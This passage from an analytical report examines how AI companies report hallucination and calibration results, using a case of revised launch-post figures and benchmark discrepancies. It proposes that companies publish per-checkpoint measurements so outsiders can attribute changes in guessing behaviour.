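The companies' own documents add little evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine recent model families, though they call their review illustrative and accept that they may have missed isolated cases.

Some companies report hallucination rates, but these are hard to interpret without knowing how they were measured. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra from a single afternoon. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one saved a few hours later, while the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance.

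Both of OpenAI's figures are far below the 51% that GPT-6 Astra scored on AA-Omniscience in the same month. Part of the difference could come from the denominator, since Astra's wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are about 19% of all questions. The rest presumably reflects easier questions or a different standard for what counts as a hallucination. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could think the model almost never makes things up, or that it does so half the time.

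### Why outsiders can't isolate training length

When a new release guesses more often than the last one, longer training is only one possible cause. The company may also have changed the base model, the training data, the reward for declining, or the system prompt. The effort setting alone can change the score of the same base model. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at its standard setting. Some entries on the AA-Omniscience leaderboard combine two models, such as Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so a tester can't assume that every answer came from the same weights.

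More releases wouldn't solve this, because companies change several of these things at once. An outsider needs checkpoints from a single run, or the company's measurements of them. A company could test its own checkpoints on one fixed set of private questions, at one effort setting, and publish the results without releasing any weights. The results would need to include the amount of training behind each checkpoint and, for each question, the grade, the confidence scores and whether the model declined. For each declined question, they should also include the answer the model gave when it wasn't allowed to decline.

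With a file like this, outsiders could tell whether a higher hallucination rate came from a lower cut-off or a weaker signal. Most of it would take little work to produce. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, the standard measures need only a confidence score and a grade for each answer, and most benchmarks in use already provide both.
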